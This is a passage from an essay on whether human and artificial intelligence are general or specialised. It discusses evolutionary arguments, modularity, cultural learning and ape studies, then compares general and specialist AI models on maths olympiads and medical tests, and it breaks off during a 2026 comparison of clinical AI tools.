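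### Elapsed time and difficulty

People can use the time an ability took to evolve to support opposite conclusions about how difficult it is. Brooks saw the long history of animals as evidence that perception and movement are hard. Patel suggests that animal intelligence may be simple, because it appeared soon after there was enough oxygen for animals. But he places squirrel-level intelligence too early, attributing it to animals that appeared around 600 million years ago, more than 300 million years before the first mammals.

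Years are also a poor measure of how much trial and error there was. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate that the animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million humans, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total, or less than a ten-millionth as many. Most of evolution also had little to do with intelligence. Larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection can act against them. Much of the remaining selection concerned unrelated matters, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites.

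Several writers, including Moravec, have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom focus on a deeper problem with this argument, called an observation selection effect. They compare a world where intelligence is easy to reach by small improvements and evolves on most planets that have life with one where it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved here is much weaker evidence that it was easy than it appears to be.

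The physicist Brandon Carter showed in the 1980s that this effect also distorts timing. Suppose that a planet can support life for five billion years, and that intelligence requires two unlikely steps, one after the other. One would take 100 billion years on average and the other ten trillion, so it is 100 times as hard. Only about one planet in 80,000 completes both in time. Because each step's average wait is so much longer than five billion years, the step is about equally likely to happen in any year of the period. The probability that the steps take *t*₁ and *t*₂ years is then roughly proportional to

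(1/100 billion) × (1/10 trillion)

for every pair of times that add up to five billion years or less. The product is the same for every such pair, so on the successful planets neither step tends to take longer than the other. Each takes about 5/3, or 1.7, billion years on average. With *n* such steps in a period of length *T*, each takes about *T*/(*n* + 1), however hard it is.

So the long history of perception doesn't show that perception was harder to evolve than some other very unlikely step. The short human step is more informative. Six or seven million years is far less than the model predicts for a very unlikely step, unless the wait began earlier, which it may well have. If any clever mammal or bird could have started down the same path, it took perhaps 100 million years for one to do so, and the six or seven million years only measure how long the change took after that.

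Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, because the selection effect applies only to our own ancestors. Humans would exist even if octopuses had not become intelligent. Shulman points out in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all became clever after their lines separated from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. That suggests their level of intelligence was fairly easy to reach from there. He sees three possible explanations: human-level intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a very unlikely step between crows and humans, or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. If only an animal with such a nervous system could lead to humans, we would necessarily descend from one.

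Which explanation deserves the most weight depends partly on how people should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. The biology matters more under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, where people reason as though they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Shulman and Bostrom find that under rules like self-sampling, the view that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve remains consistent with the evidence, although the evidence excludes many versions of it. They conclude that human evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that engineers can build human-level AI.

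None of this weakens the claim that humans transfer skills between tasks. The selection effect concerns how easily creatures with that ability arise, and humans clearly did arise.

### How much a genome can specify

The size of the human genome also limits how much evolution could have supplied. DNA has only four letters, so each needs two bits, and 3.1 billion letters come to about 775 megabytes, roughly an eighth of the size of GPT-2's weights. Patel puts human DNA at three gigabytes, which is about right if each letter takes up one byte.

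A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore cannot specify the strength of each connection, and much of that detail has to come from growth and learning.

What the genome specifies need not be a general learning method, because a short rule can produce a large and very particular structure. For example, one rule could set millions of connections by linking every cell in the eye's map of the visual field to the matching cell in the brain's map. A strong chess program that can do nothing but play chess fits into a few megabytes, so a genome has room for the equivalent of hundreds of such programs. Animals clearly inherit some detailed abilities. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) gives the example of a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother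 within a few dozen minutes, too soon to have learned how by moving its muscles at random.

The size limit rules out people inheriting most of what they know the way a trained model stores it, as a separate value for each connection. It leaves open whether they inherit one general method, many specialised mental modules, or both.

### Is evolution more like pretraining or like writing the code?

Karpathy compares evolution to the pretraining of language models. A network with random weights would make no progress by trial and error, just as a zebra would make none by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution gives animals a powerful starting point, and pretraining on internet documents gives language models one that reinforcement learning can then improve. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", meaning a crude substitute that works with the technology available.

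If evolution gives humans broad pretraining and they then adapt to particular jobs, language models get their abilities in much the same way. Human versatility is then evidence that current methods can produce a wide range of abilities.

Patel objected, partly because the genome is so small, that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a system, a person's lifetime of learning to the training, and the adult to the trained system. Evolution has no counterpart in the training run because the engineers take its place. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* adds a reason to distinguish evolution from training.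 The animals of one generation together take many billions of small learning steps, and nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, whereas training changes the model's weights directly and keeps the result.

If Byrnes is right, human history supports general trained systems less than it seems to. It shows the value of a good learning algorithm, but a firm could use such an algorithm to train one system on accounts and another on contracts, much as people train as accountants or lawyers. A trained accountant can handle more kinds of task than an invoice template can, but still can't do a surgeon's job.

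Karpathy accepted much of Patel's objection. He thinks pretraining fills a model with knowledge and, separately, builds small algorithms inside the network, including those that let the model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. He suspects the knowledge gets in the way, because models rely on it and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of it and keep what he calls a cognitive core, which would be closer to what Sutskever wants.

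Karpathy considers a model's use of its prompt the nearest thing it has to learning within a lifetime. Patel compared how much a model can store from training and from a prompt, using a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The weights have room for about 0.07 bits per training token, whereas the model's temporary memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of a prompt, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to working memory. Patel's figures measure storage rather than understanding, and the temporary memory is normally gone when the conversation ends, so the model doesn't retain what it learned as a person learning a job would.

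Nobody will probably settle the matter by repeating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in a single year. If each neuron is simulated with a simple model that needs 1,000 operations per second, the total is 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Their estimates range from 10³¹ for simpler models to 10⁴⁴ for more detailed ones, while the fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom did not know whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

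Pretraining may also have no counterpart in human history. Sutskever sees some resemblance to evolution and some to childhood, but doesn't think there is a human analogue. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, yet understands what they know more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. Karpathy makes a similar distinction when he describes language models as ghosts, imperfect copies of what people have written, which start from a different place than animals and may never come to resemble them. He thinks they could still be extremely useful, as planes are without being much like birds. If pretraining has no human counterpart, humans still show that broad transfer is possible, but only tests of models can show how much of it they have.

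## Is human intelligence general, or a set of specialised abilities?

According to the fourth premise, people are proof that a mind can handle tasks it did not evolve for. Some researchers deny that human intelligence is general, and in December 2025 two of the best-known figures in AI publicly argued about this.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people play badly because they lack the memory to search the huge tree of possible moves and replies.

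Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, which is the practical point of the no free lunch theorem. He used "general" to mean that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. On chess, he was more impressed that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

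LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, according to the online broker Webull's news feed. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain can in theory compute anything a computer can, but said it is very inefficient at most problems.

He also estimated what share of possible visual tasks a brain can do. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals to the brain, or about 10^301,030. A yes-or-no visual task assigns a yes or no to each signal, so there are about 2^(10^301,030) possible tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each stored in 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different settings, so it can do only a vanishingly small fraction of these tasks.

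Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, restate his position in a February 2026 paper. They discuss two reasons for calling humans general: an educated adult can do many different things, and people can specialise in almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is far weaker than programs that are no longer hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. The researchers think people adapt superbly to the kinds of tasks that mattered to their ancestors' survival and poorly to other kinds.

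### What is left once the words are settled

Hassabis and LeCun both accept that a brain with unlimited time and memory could compute anything, and that a real brain must specialise. They disagree about whether "general" should describe what a brain could do without those limits or what a real brain can do within them.

Neither man's formal argument helps much with the choice between narrow and general AI. Hassabis's definition is too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks of it as versatile. His definition does refer to learning, but it sets no limit on the data or time the learning may take. LeCun's calculation is too strict, since every physical machine fails it. Nearly all of the tasks he counts, like the problems in the no free lunch theorem, have no pattern, and nobody would want them done.

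The chess example is also weaker than it looks. A program that beats Carlsen shows that he is far from the best possible player, but it can only play chess, while Carlsen has other skills. In December 2019, he briefly ranked first among about seven million players of an online fantasy football game.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that some valuable tasks are beyond human ability, such as working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence by thought alone. They conclude that AI shouldn't take human abilities as its target, and propose what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything people do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is close to what Hassabis means by generality, with a limit on learning time added. The Decoder's *Deepmind's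 Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reported that in May 2026 LeCun endorsed a remark often credited to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

Both men value the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, and people clearly have some of it. The main question is whether it comes from one powerful way of learning, many specialised parts, or what people learn from one another. An engineer who wanted to copy it would build something different in each case.

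### The case for dedicated mechanisms

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind consists largely of mechanisms, or modules, that evolved for particular problems, such as recognising faces, avoiding poisonous plants or noticing when someone cheats. Researchers call this view massive modularity.

*Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) starts from the observation that different problems often need different solutions. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into a bush to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. If there were only one general alarm, the other monkeys would not know which of these to do. Similarly, the preferences a woman uses to choose food would not help her choose a suitable mate.

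They then argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have survived, for three reasons. First, a learner needs some definition of error, and errors differ between areas of life. Having sex with a close relative is a mistake, but so is refusing to help one, so a general rule to approach relatives or to avoid them would fail in one of these cases. Second, some useful regularities appear only over many generations, so nobody can learn them in one lifetime. Third, a general learner faces a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible courses of action multiplies with every step.

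A made-up example shows how severe the combinatorial explosion is. Suppose that a hungry person can do any of ten things at each step and that finding food takes 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take about three trillion years. If inherited preferences leave only two sensible options at each step, there are 2²⁰ sequences, or about a million, and trying them all would take about 12 days.

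Cosmides and Tooby argue that a single problem allows so many possible actions that an animal needs a specialised mechanism with built-in knowledge of that problem. Supporters of general AI also start from a very large number of possibilities, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they count problems rather than actions, and think there are too many for anyone to build in knowledge of each one.

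Both can be right, because built-in knowledge is useful only if a problem keeps coming back. Snakes threatened our ancestors for millions of years, so natural selection had time to build in knowledge of them, but invoices are too recent for that. Cosmides and Tooby themselves dismiss the advantage of solving problems that our ancestors rarely or never met, because selection could not have rewarded it. Dedicated mechanisms therefore suit tasks that are valuable, frequent and stable, as configuring VAX computers was for Digital.

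But a list of ancestral modules doesn't explain how people handle invoices. In a later chapter, *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which can also exploit new or passing circumstances. They think people have both, but find it deeply puzzling how improvisational intelligence is possible. They tentatively suggest that it arises from many dedicated mechanisms bundled together, with a system that tracks the contexts in which each piece of information holds. Such a system lets someone reason about what John believes without coming to believe it too. Cyc used contexts in a similar way to keep the vampires in *Dracula* separate from its medical knowledge.

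On this account, an AI developer would need many purpose-built parts and a good way of connecting them. Language models don't fit that prediction well, because they start with random weights and acquire a wide range of skills by one method. But they don't show that Cosmides and Tooby are wrong about people. Engineers define error for a language model as a wrong prediction of the next token, and its training text records regularities that people took many generations to notice. So at least two of the three reasons a purely general animal would fail are much weaker for a model.

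People's need for specialised knowledge doesn't imply that they have specialised mental machinery. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher Richard Samuels compares massive modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of such machinery, with the library model. In the library model, the mind inherits separate bodies of knowledge about plants, faces or other people, and applies the same general reasoning to all of them, as one reader can use many books. Samuels argues that the main arguments for massive modularity give no reason to prefer it to the library model.

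Researchers also use the word "module" in different senses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine typical features of a module, including that it works fast, works automatically and uses only its own limited information. *Modularity in cognition*, a defence of the evolutionary psychologists, replies that they mean only a part with a specialised function. But in that looser sense, a mechanism that specialises in unfamiliar problems could also be a module, so massive modularity would not rule out a general problem solver.

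### General mechanisms for unfamiliar problems

In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, the psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue that people do have a domain-general mechanism. They accept that a mind with nothing built in could not have evolved, but they think inherited motives are enough to make general mechanisms useful. Hunger gives a child a goal without fixing how to achieve it. The child can cry for a parent, copy a sibling, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. Hunger also reduces the combinatorial explosion of possible actions, because the child can ignore those unrelated to food.

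Chiappe and MacDonald's other main point is that novelty was a regular part of ancestral life. European pollen records show that the landscape switched repeatedly between moist forest and cold, dry grassland over the past million years, sometimes within decades. Animals could not evolve a module for each change, but selection could favour those that coped well with change in general. Chiappe and MacDonald point out that brains in the human lineage grew most when the climate was most unstable. This fits their argument, although brain growth in a single lineage can coincide with many things.

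Experiments on animals provide more direct evidence. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, a setup that wild ravens never encounter. Some ravens soon worked out how to pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again. They did not pull up strings that held a rock. Pulling and holding may both be innate, but the sequence was new. In another experiment, pigeons learned separately to push a box and to peck at an object resembling a banana. They could then combine the two skills to solve a new problem, while pigeons that had learned only one could not.

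Chiappe and MacDonald identify the human mechanism mainly with working memory, the ability to keep goals and relevant facts in mind while ignoring distractions. In one set of studies, working memory and reasoning scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Scores on a test of abstract patterns and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, correlated at 0.77, though the two tasks have little in common except the need to manage several goals. Patients with damage to the front of the brain scored 20 to 60 points lower on a test of unfamiliar problems than healthy people with similar acquired knowledge.

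Brain injuries are better evidence for general intelligence than correlations between test scores. People who do well on one test may do well on another because they are healthier or had more schooling, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once. Damage that leaves knowledge largely intact but impairs new problem-solving suggests that some part of the brain is used for many kinds of unfamiliar task.

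General ability also seems to matter less with practice. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman found that it predicted people's performance when they began to learn a skill, but no longer did after enough practice, provided that the task stayed much the same. So a person may rely on a general mechanism for a new task and on something much more specialised once the task is routine. An AI system that worked this way would have a broad reasoning component that takes on new tasks, calls on specialised parts when needed, and hands tasks over to them once those tasks stop changing.

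### New tasks from old parts

Robin Hanson's account, in which the brain contains a very large set of evolved tools, relies less on general machinery. He compares the brain to the chemistry of a single-celled organism. The organism makes far more kinds of enzyme (the proteins that drive its chemical reactions) than it needs in any one place. This surplus uses up resources, but it means a small change can often produce a useful new combination. Bodies did not evolve a similar surplus of bones, because they don't need spare ones ready for new uses.

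Hanson thinks evolution, learning and culture all search for good combinations of mental tools. Learning searches within a lifetime, and culture searches across generations, once people can copy one another's habits reliably. He notes that people can lose a surprising amount of brain tissue, sometimes half the brain, and still function well. This is consistent with several combinations of tools being able to do the same job, but also with a single flexible learner retraining its remaining tissue.

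Hanson expects AI to improve gradually as engineers collect more and better tools, with occasional jumps when a system gains the last tool that an important job requires. Language models have not followed this forecast closely, because their range of abilities grew from one training method applied to more data. A weaker form of the forecast still holds if training itself builds many tools inside the network. Karpathy suspects that it does, and talks about the small algorithms that pretraining creates.

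The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that children learn to read by adapting areas of the brain that evolved for recognising objects, which he calls neuronal recycling. A small area on the underside of the left side of the brain responds to written words in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese. This suggests that brain areas cannot adapt freely to any task, because reading might then end up in different places in different people.

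In 2010 Dehaene and his colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and the rest had learned as children. The better people could read, the more strongly the brain's visual word form area responded to writing. In readers it also responded slightly less to faces, possibly because reading competes with face recognition for space. A later study that scanned ten children repeatedly as they learned to read suggests the competition is milder. Reading mostly took over tissue that had not yet specialised much, and the areas for faces did not shrink.

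A 2012 experiment in France provides further evidence. Six baboons learned to tell four-letter English words from meaningless strings of letters with about 75% accuracy. Baboons have no language, so they must have used visual abilities that evolved for other things.

The older parts of the brain also affect how people learn. The visual system treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps people recognise a tiger from either side. But it also makes "b" and "d" harder to tell apart, and many children write letters backwards at first. This is an example of negative transfer, and people have to unlearn the habit.

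Recycling suggests that an AI model should learn a new task easily when something it has already learned nearly fits, and should make characteristic mistakes when the fit is poor. For example, document models that have already learned about language and page layout need relatively little data about receipts when they are fine-tuned. GPT-3's failure to restore reversed words also fits this pattern, because reversing a word requires information about its individual letters, which GPT-3's tokens mostly don't provide because they usually contain several letters each.

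Reading also suggests that human intelligence may be both general and specialised. Children pick up speech without lessons, but they need years of deliberate effort to read well. Chiappe and MacDonald report correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between reading skill and IQ. Skilled reading relies on specialised brain areas, but a more general ability seems to help people learn it.

### What people learn from one another

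Hassabis's examples of human generality, chess and the 747, show less about individual minds than he implies. No single person invented modern chess. The game spread from India through Persia to Europe over centuries, and the queen gained its present moves only in the late 1400s. Boeing credits about 50,000 people with building the first 747s, and all of them relied on mathematics and metallurgy that others had worked out.

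In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains human success mainly by the skills and ideas that earlier generations accumulated. He argues that people owe much of what looks like individual intelligence to this knowledge, and he tests the claim by looking at capable people who lose access to it. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves and ate it in large amounts, but they grew weaker and died. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and the Yandruwandha way of preparing it removes much of the danger. Burke and Wills had brains as large as anybody's and a strong motive to make their food safe, but they didn't know that nardoo could harm them.

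Henrich also uses a simple model with two imaginary populations. A member of the first, the Geniuses, has a one in ten chance of inventing a useful tool in a lifetime. For a member of the second, the Butterflies, the chance is one in a thousand. But each Genius has one friend to learn from, and each Butterfly has ten. Anyone who hasn't invented the tool has a 50% chance of learning it from each friend who has it. If *g* and *b* are the shares of Geniuses and Butterflies who end up with the tool, then

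*g* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*g*

*b* = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5*b*)¹⁰]

The solutions are *g* = 18% and *b* = 99.9%. Nearly all the Butterflies have the tool, although each is a hundred times less likely to invent it.

The result depends heavily on how well both groups copy. If the chance of learning from a friend is 5% instead of 50%, the Geniuses' share falls to about 10% and the Butterflies' to 0.2%. When each person has ten friends, the tool spreads widely only if the chance of copying it from any one of them is above roughly 10%. A modest improvement in copying could therefore have had a very large effect by crossing the kind of threshold Hanson has in mind.

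If Henrich is right, a system could become useful at many tasks by gaining broad access to human culture, without being much better than a chimpanzee at solving problems alone. Pretraining a language model works at least partly this way. This would also explain why such a model is less reliable at things people haven't written down, such as the biologist's method of telling macrophages from other dots. To add to culture as well as draw on it, the model would still need a way to keep and pass on what it discovers at work, something like Henrich's network of friends.

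Culture can't be the whole explanation, because someone still has to make the discoveries, and learners have to understand a technique well enough to apply it to a new case. The question is whether humans first differed from other apes in general problem-solving or in learning from others.

### Comparing toddlers with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, designed a study to separate these possibilities. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as the experimenter moved the cups, or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others concerned the social world, such as copying a demonstrated way to open a tube, or using the experimenter's pointing to find a reward.

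If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better at both kinds of task. In the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees were both correct about 68% of the time, and orangutans about 59%. In the social tasks, the children were correct about 74% of the time and the two ape species only 33% to 36%. The gap was especially large for learning from a demonstration, which most children managed but the apes hardly ever did, corresponding to a near-zero chance of copying in Henrich's model.

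The equal scores on the physical tasks are less surprising given that the researchers deliberately chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Older children would have beaten the apes at everything. The difference between the two sets of scores is the important result, because children who were merely ahead in general intelligence should not match chimpanzees on the physical tasks and double their score on the social ones.

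Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected to the social comparison because only the children were dealing with a member of their own species. An ape might copy another ape more readily than it copies a human.

Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the researchers looked for a general factor, a tendency for individuals who do well on some tasks to do well on all of them, and found none. They conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply more brainpower. But when William Hopkins and his colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to another 99 chimpanzees, they found signs of a general factor, and it was partly heritable.

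The tests may also be too coarse to detect what a larger brain adds. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of the apes, even though a macaque's brain is less than a quarter the size of a chimpanzee's. If the tests can't distinguish monkeys from apes, equal scores for children and chimpanzees are weak evidence that the two reason equally well about the physical world. The finding that small children are much better at learning from people is more secure, because that difference is large enough for a coarse test to detect.

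Skill at learning from others need not come at the expense of general problem-solving. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested zoo animals, so that both groups had similar living conditions, and gave them problems to solve without a demonstration. The Sumatrans did better and explored more cautiously and less roughly. The two species may differ for many reasons besides their social lives, so one comparison can't establish the cause. But the result fits the idea that selection for learning from others also makes animals better at learning alone. If that happened in human evolution, an ability that spread because it helped people copy one another also helped them solve problems on their own.

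## Do general systems beat specialists at the specialists' own tasks?

A mind that can learn many kinds of task may do each of them worse than a system built only for that task. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess worse than the best chess engines. Researchers have tested many general AI systems directly against specialist systems, but few of the tests are fair.

### What a fair comparison needs

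Suppose a firm tests an invoice model from 2023 against a general model from 2026, and the general model wins. Its broad training may be the reason, but it also had three more years of progress, perhaps a hundred times as much computation, and possibly a calculator that the older model lacked. To find out what breadth contributes, the firm would have to compare two systems of the same generation on the same task, with the same task data, computing budget and tools. The test questions should also be new to both, because the training data of a model trained on much of the web may include a published test and its answers.

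Almost no published comparison meets all these conditions. Companies rarely reveal how much computation or data they used, and the people who build the specialist system often run the test themselves.

If a general model reads invoices better than a specialist, a firm choosing between them has no reason to care that the general model's developer spent a hundred times as much on training, since millions of other customers share that cost. A comparison between systems with unequal resources can therefore show which one to use this year, but not whether a specialist with the same resources would have done better.

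### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, each worth seven points and requiring a full proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with two systems that did only mathematics. One, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind first had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on the ones that Lean accepted. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, combined a language model with a program that works out what follows from the facts in a diagram.

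Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved four problems in two to three days, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), whereas students have nine hours. The geometry problem took 19 seconds. People first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof could not solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

A year later, general reasoning models did better. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemini called Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35. Both models read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. In July 2026, two Chinese systems scored the full 42 points, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants reached.

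| Year | System | Built for | Result | Who checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Mathematics | 28 points | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General use, with extra training in mathematics | 35 points | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General use | 35 points | Three former medallists |
| 2025 | Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic | Mathematics | 5 of 6 problems | Lean |
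| 2026 | dots-note-3.0, from Xiaohongshu (RedNote) | Language model, details undisclosed | 42 points | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Celia, from Huawei | Undisclosed | 42 points | IMO graders |

AlphaProof was a year older than the general models that beat it, so their win doesn't show that general models overtook the specialists within a year. Aristotle, a specialist of the same generation as Deep Think, solved just as many problems. There was another tie in 2026, when an investor, Deedy Das, tried that year's problems on four more systems. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot got full marks, and so did one from Axiom Math, a start-up that concentrates on mathematics. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude graded those answers, so they count for less than the official results. Even if the grades are right, they can't show which of the four systems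 is better, because all four got full marks.

The general models were also partly specialised. Google gave Deep Think a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general hints on how to approach the olympiad. Neither company behind the 2026 winners has published enough detail for outsiders to compare model size, computing power or number of attempts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

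AlphaProof had an early lead because its objective was precise. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so the system could practise on millions of problems without a human marker. Nobody could mark proofs written in ordinary language at that scale, and language models often made mistakes when writing them. By 2025 developers had evidently found ways to train on such proofs, and the specialist's lead in scores disappeared. A Lean proof is still easier to trust, because a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the problem.

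### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. Roughly half of its training text was financial, including decades of the company's own archives. Later that year, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on some of the same tasks. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, compared with about 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

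Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so BloombergGPT, with 50 billion weights and 569 billion training tokens, required about 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (569 × 10⁹), or 1.7 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, more than 100 times as many. GPT-4's win over BloombergGPT therefore shows that a hundredfold advantage in computation can outweigh a large private archive. Many people took the result as proof that specialised language models were a waste of money, but it doesn't show what the archive would have added to a model of GPT-4's size.

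Medicine provides fairer tests because developers often make medical models by fine-tuning general ones. Researchers can then compare two models of the same size and design that differ mainly in medical training. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical tests and found that fine-tuning improved general models with hardly any losses. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% and 20% for two small medical models over the models they came from. But *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tested how well models criticise biomedical articles, found a significant difference between only one specialist and its general counterpart.

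So medical training usually helps, other things being equal, but general models keep improving. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score in the same comparison that found gains of 17% and 20%. A developer who spends a year adapting a general model may find that the next general model has already caught up.

The largest general models usually lead on written medical questions. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses recent cases so that models can't have memorised them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first of 38 models with 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found a similar ranking, but notes that its medical models were smaller and often older than the general ones, so their lower scores are not evidence that medical tuning fails.

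One exception is the medical model Baichuan M3, which ranked third of 12 on the open-ended questions that Warner and colleagues used. It was behind two OpenAI models but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and a general Qwen model of its own size. The Qwen model did very slightly better on questions with a single correct answer. Medical tuning may therefore improve how a model explains things to patients and doctors more than it improves recall of facts, although language models graded the open-ended answers and their biases may have affected the results.

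Specialists also do well for their size. Google's MedGemma comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the larger version outscored Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, which both have many more weights. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, and that the small version needed a 500th of the computation of the most computationally demanding model in the comparison. MedGemma lost only a little of its general ability by specializing.

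The difference between text and images probably comes from what general models are trained on. Medical textbooks, journal abstracts and exam questions are all over the web, so a general model has already trained on much of the text that a specialist medical model would use. Hospitals keep most of their scans private, so a developer who obtains a large set of labelled X-rays may have data that a general model was never trained on.

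### A dispute over doctors' questions

Most of these tests use exam questions or written cases. Two studies from 2026 used real questions from doctors and reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a popular AI tool for doctors that bases its answers on the medical literature.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed. The researchers started with 500 questions from two public tests, then added 100 from practising doctors after peer reviewers objected that the general models might have trained on the test answers. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. The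 general models beat the clinical tools on all three sets of questions.

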